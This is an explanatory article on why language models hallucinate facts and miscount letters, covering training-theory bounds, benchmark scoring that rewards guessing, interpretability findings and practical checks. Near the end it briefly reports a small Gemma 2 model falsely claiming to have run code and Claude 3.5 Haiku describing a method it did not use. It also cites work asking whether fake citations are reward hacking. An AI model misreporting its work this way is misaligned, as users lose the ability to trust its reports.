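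Developers can supply the date in the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the user's question. A version of OLMo 2 trained with such prompts stated the supplied year correctly for 94.6% of the 351 years from 1900 to 2250. But the year implied by its verb tenses matched the supplied year in only 1.7% of cases. In principle, a model could therefore correctly say that it is 2026 and still write about 2025 as if it were in the future.

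The 1.7% figure probably exaggerates the practical problem, because most of the supplied years were decades or centuries away from the training data. The implied year always stayed between 2019 and 2030. It matched the supplied year when the researchers used 2029, but supplying 2017 left it at 2020, so even a nearby year didn't always work.

The researchers also edited the model's weights using ROME and MEMIT. ROME changed the stated year to the target year in all eight trials, but the year implied by the verbs stayed between 2020 and 2023. MEMIT brought the implied year to within six years of the target, while the stated year remained 2022 or 2023. Prompting and retraining also often changed one year without the other, so a single stored date is unlikely. The edits alone don't prove that the model stores two separate dates, because edits often miss related prompts.

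## When to trust a count or a recalled fact

A wrong answer from a language model usually looks like a right one. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. How models learn from text and how developers score them both help explain why the model guessed instead of abstaining.

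### Why training on text leads to guesses

In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), Kalai and Vempala argued that a model that predicts text well should produce some falsehoods even if its training text contains none. For example, a model can learn what a birthday looks like and how often people state one, but no pattern connects a name to a date. If the training text never gave a person's birthday, the model can only guess, and it will be wrong 364 times out of 365.

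A method that goes back to Alan Turing can estimate how often this happens. The share of items in a sample that occur exactly once estimates the chance that the next item will be new. Suppose the training text states 1,000 birthdays, and 200 of those statements are about people whose birthday appears only once. About 20% of further statements would then be about people whose birthday the text never gave, so a base model (one without chat training) should get at least about 20% wrong. The 200 people are used only to estimate this rate, and the predicted errors concern the people whose birthdays are missing from the text.

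Kalai and colleagues extended the argument to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know". Suppose there are N training examples, a share s of them are one-offs, and each question has w possible wrong answers. They prove that, with a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ s − 2/w − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

For birthdays, w is 364. The term δ measures poor calibration. A calibrated model's probabilities match real frequencies, just as it rains on 30% of the days for which a calibrated forecaster predicts a 30% chance of rain. With s = 20% and δ = 0, the formula guarantees an error rate of at least 18% for 100 million training examples but only 7.7% for one million, so "at least 20%" is an approximation for very large training sets. The formula also assumes error-free text, answers without any pattern, and questions that come up as often as they do in training. A chat model that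 has learned to abstain can have an error rate below the bound, because it is no longer calibrated in this sense.

The proof uses the language model as a judge of whether statements are true. It counts a statement as true if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible false statements and |V| the number of valid ones. The judge then faces a mixture that is half true statements and half random false ones, and

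error rate ≥ 2 × (share the judge gets wrong) − |V|/|E| − δ

If a model has never seen a person's birthday and gives each date a probability of 1/365, every date falls just below the threshold of 1/364. The judge therefore labels every date false, which is wrong for half the mixture. Here δ is 0, and the bound is 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%. The model's actual error rate is almost the same, at 364/365.

Kalai and colleagues attribute miscounts to a different cause, a poor model of the task, because letter counts follow a rule that a model could learn. DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials when asked how many D's are in "DEEPSEEK", while the thinking model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out and correctly found one. The word's tokens are "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K". Although the only D is its own token, the model still had to recall that the other tokens contain none.

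Published objections mostly concern how much the bound explains. According to *Innovation* (2026), the 2023 version gives no information once the training text is large enough, unless one adds an assumption about how probable the unseen facts are. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) tested the relation and found that it holds qualitatively, but the exact numbers varied too much between models and datasets for the bound to be used to predict error rates.

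Invented references are a harder case. Books and articles usually appear many times in training text, so the lower bound on errors about them is small, yet models are notorious for making them up. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, reply that frequent errors don't contradict a lower bound and that a neural network is less reliable than a database of titles. This is a fair defence of the theorem, but one of the most troublesome kinds of hallucination still needs another explanation.

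### What scoring rewards

Chat training could teach a model to abstain, and to some extent it does. Kalai and colleagues argue that common tests work against this. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs L points, and abstaining earns 0. A model with a probability p of being right can expect

p − L(1 − p)

points from answering. This is above zero only if p is greater than L/(1 + L). With a penalty of 3, answering pays only above 75% confidence. (The 2025 paper misprints this penalty as 2.) With no penalty, any chance of being right makes a guess worthwhile.

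| Penalty for a wrong answer | Answering pays above | Expected score at 60% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.6 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.2 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.6 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.0 |

Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues reviewed in 2025 gave no credit for "I don't know". SimpleQA results show how this affects rankings. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost every question and got over three quarters wrong, but it scored slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which abstained often and made far fewer errors.

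This shows that accuracy scores favour guessing, but not how much of the guessing in real products comes from developers' efforts to raise those scores. *Paper close reading why language models hallucinate*, a post on the forum LessWrong, asks why hallucinations in the leading closed models have declined while their benchmark scores have risen. It also suggests that models hallucinate partly because the people or programs grading answers during training don't always know the truth, so they may reward a plausible falsehood over an admission of ignorance. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) objects that the theory names both missing knowledge and bad incentives but doesn't separate them empirically. Its own experiment compares questions about obscure but real items with questions that have no answer. The model is about equally unable to answer both kinds, but an honest reply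 to the first kind differs from an honest reply to the second.

A program that answers only from a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else, never hallucinates. It would be of little use as an assistant, but it shows that avoiding hallucination is a matter of choosing how much to leave unanswered. Kalai and colleagues give this example in response to researchers who consider hallucination unavoidable. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes an argument for that view, a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can be free of hallucination on all inputs.

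### Whether a model can tell that it doesn't know

To abstain at the right time, a model needs some internal sign that knowledge is missing. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found one in Google's Gemma 2 models, as reported in *Do I Know This Entity?*. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites an internal vector as a sum of a few directions from a large set. Researchers call these directions features, and many respond to something recognisable.

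The team asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. They then looked for features that were active at the last token of the name for one group but not the other. The features that best separated the groups were in the middle layers and worked for all four kinds of entity. One responded to known names such as "Michael Jordan" and "Yellow Submarine", and another to unknown names such as "Michael Joordan" and "Turquoise Submarine".

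The researchers added these features to the chat model's vectors to test whether they affect its answers. When they strengthened the "unknown" feature, the 2-billion-weight model refused to answer nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities, as well as a question about a famous basketball player. Strengthening the "known" feature made it invent facts about Wilson Brown, a nonexistent player it normally declined to answer questions about. But across the 100 questions, strengthening that feature reduced refusals only slightly.

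The added vectors were about twice as large as the model's own, so they might have disrupted it in ways that have little to do with knowledge. As a control, the researchers also added random features of the same size. A gentler change gave better evidence. When the researchers altered the weights so that no component could write the "unknown" feature into the residual stream, refusals fell sharply. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

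These features track whether a model can recall facts about an entity, not whether the facts are in its weights. They also track familiarity with the entity in general rather than knowledge of the particular answer. Under the study's rule, a player would count as known if the model knew his team and position, even if it had never learned his birthday. The model could therefore answer a question about his birthday that it would refuse to answer about an unfamiliar player.

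*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) describes features in Claude 3.5 Haiku that make it decline to answer by default, and "known entity" features that suppress this default when the model recognises a name. When the researchers asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he didn't write. They suggest that his familiar name suppressed the refusal, although the model couldn't recall a paper of his.

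### How often current models guess

AA-Omniscience tests models without search tools and discourages guessing. A right answer adds a point, a wrong one subtracts a point, and abstaining scores zero, so answering raises the expected score only when the model is more than 50% likely to be right. The benchmark also reports a hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among all the questions the model did not get right. This rate measures how often a model answers anyway when it lacks the answer, so it can be high even if most of the model's answers are right.

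In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which dates from October 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads with a net score of 54, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable has the highest accuracy, at 68%, and Carbon has a hallucination rate of 11%. From these figures one can work out approximately how two of the models divided the questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained or partly right | Right, as a share of right and wrong answers |
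|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 93% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 76% |

Fable answers more questions correctly than Carbon, but users have more reason to trust a definite answer from Carbon. Fable's calculated hallucination rate is about 69%. The same calculation gives 86% for GPT-5.5, which had the highest accuracy in Artificial Analysis' spring results, at 57%.

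A low hallucination rate isn't enough either. The lowest in the current version is 4%, for Gemini 4 Argon, but Argon is not among the top three on net score, so it must have answered fewer than half of the questions correctly. In Artificial Analysis' September results, on the older set of questions, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, at 1%. Its name indicates about a billion weights, and such a small model probably achieved this by declining most questions.

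When the benchmark appeared in November 2025, the lowest rate that Artificial Analysis (2025) highlighted among the leading models was 28%, for Claude 4.5 Haiku. The questions have since changed, so the scores aren't strictly comparable. But some developers have evidently found ways to make strong models abstain much more often, which supports the LessWrong objection that accuracy tests don't force models to guess. None of these figures is an error rate for ordinary use, because the questions are difficult and come from fields such as law, health and software engineering.

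### What different checks catch

The simplest check is to ask the model how sure it is. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* cites research that found larger models reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. But Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4, in which the base model was well calibrated and later training made it less so.

Their 2026 study also tested whether models act on their confidence. They gave Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 the SimpleQA questions and told the models how much credit they would get for abstaining. When that credit was equivalent to a 1-point penalty for a wrong answer, every model did better than when the scoring was unstated. GPT-5's net score, for example, rose from 0.05 to 0.18. When it was equivalent to a 3-point penalty, the models should have answered only if they were more than 75%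 sure, but all four scored below zero, which means that fewer than 75% of the answers they gave were right.

Telling a model that it may abstain can therefore prevent some guesses. In the LessWrong post, DeepSeek's chat model made up a birthday for Kalai three times but abstained when the question explicitly offered that option. Asking a model how confident it is does little against errors it can't detect, which probably include many miscounts.

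Comparing repeated answers works better against guesses about arbitrary facts, because two random guesses at a birthday have only a 1 in 365 chance of agreeing. Kalai and colleagues had each model answer every question twice and then judge whether its two answers were consistent. If they weren't, the model abstained. The table gives percentages of all questions, calculated from the published scores.

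| Model | Right, one answer | Wrong, one answer | Right, with the check | Wrong, with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The check removed about two thirds of the first three models' errors and a third of Opus 4.5's, along with some right answers. When a model's two answers agreed, they were right about 87% of the time for Gemini but only 63% for Opus. Even without the check, Opus had abstained on a third of the questions, so its remaining errors may have been the ones it was more likely to repeat.

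Agreement between repeated answers means little if a model makes the same mistake every time. Qwen 2.5 32B tends to answer 12 for lists of 11 items, so it could give the same wrong count twice, and models could repeat many outdated answers in the same way. Wrong counts that vary only between 2 and 3, like DeepSeek-V3's, will also often match. Starting a new conversation each time keeps the first answer from influencing the next.

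Thinking helps a model spell out a word and can recover facts that it has encoded but doesn't recall directly, but it can't supply a fact that training never provided. In the LessWrong post's test, DeepSeek's model with thinking switched on counted the D's correctly but still invented a birthday, in more elaborate ways than before. The test was informal, but the result is what one would expect if a miscount comes from a failed computation and a false birthday from a missing fact. Longer thinking is therefore a better reason to trust a count than an obscure date.

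Search is the natural remedy for missing or outdated facts. In the PopQA experiments, retrieved passages supplied facts that the weights lacked. Search can still return a wrong or irrelevant page, and some facts, such as a private person's birthday, may not be online. It also doesn't fix counting, as the miscounts in Google's overviews showed.

The user also has to open the source. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* mentions lawyers who were fined $5,000 for submitting legal research with invented cases they believed were real. Looking up each case would have shown which ones were invented, but asking the model whether it was sure might not have.

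Running code is the best check for a count, because it avoids both tokenization and the model's own counting. The model can still copy the text wrongly or write a program that answers a different question, for instance if it misreads an ambiguous date. The user should also check that the code ran, because a model may falsely claim to have run it, as the small Gemma 2 model often did.

Developers and others with access to a model's internals can use probes. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) applies them to long answers to flag invented entities while the model is still writing. Such a probe could catch a fabricated citation that reads well, even if the answer expresses no doubt. It isn't designed to catch a wrong letter count, which contains no invented entity. Probes also learn from labelled examples and may fail on unfamiliar ones, as the list-counting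 probe did on lists longer than those in its training.

### Hard tasks and easy ones

A language model that solves research-level mathematics problems may still miscount the letters in a word. We can safely assume that a person who solves such problems can count letters, because people learn the easy skill first and use it in learning the hard one. Language models learn both from text, and the amount of text that teaches a skill has little to do with how easy people find it. People write out mathematical arguments at length, but hardly anyone writes down how many e's are in "seventeen". Kalai and colleagues give a similar example, the question of whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier. It may be rare in training text, and some models get it wrong.

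A model can succeed at one task and fail at a nearly identical one. Qwen 2.5 32B, for example, never miscounted 10 common words but nearly always miscounted 11. A high benchmark score may also depend on thinking time or tools that the same company's voice assistant doesn't use for quick replies. Useful evidence about a count therefore comes from testing similar counts in the same product with the same settings.

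When users ask a model why it got a count wrong, it will usually give a sensible explanation, but it can generate one without accurate access to its own computation. For example, Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 by combining an estimate of the sum with a separate calculation of its last digit. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the standard method of carrying the one.

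Letter counts are especially prone to this, because so many articles blame tokenization that a model could repeat that explanation whatever caused its own error. A user can test the explanation by typing the word with a space between the letters and asking for the count in a new conversation. If the answer is still wrong, tokenization hiding the letters can't be the whole cause.
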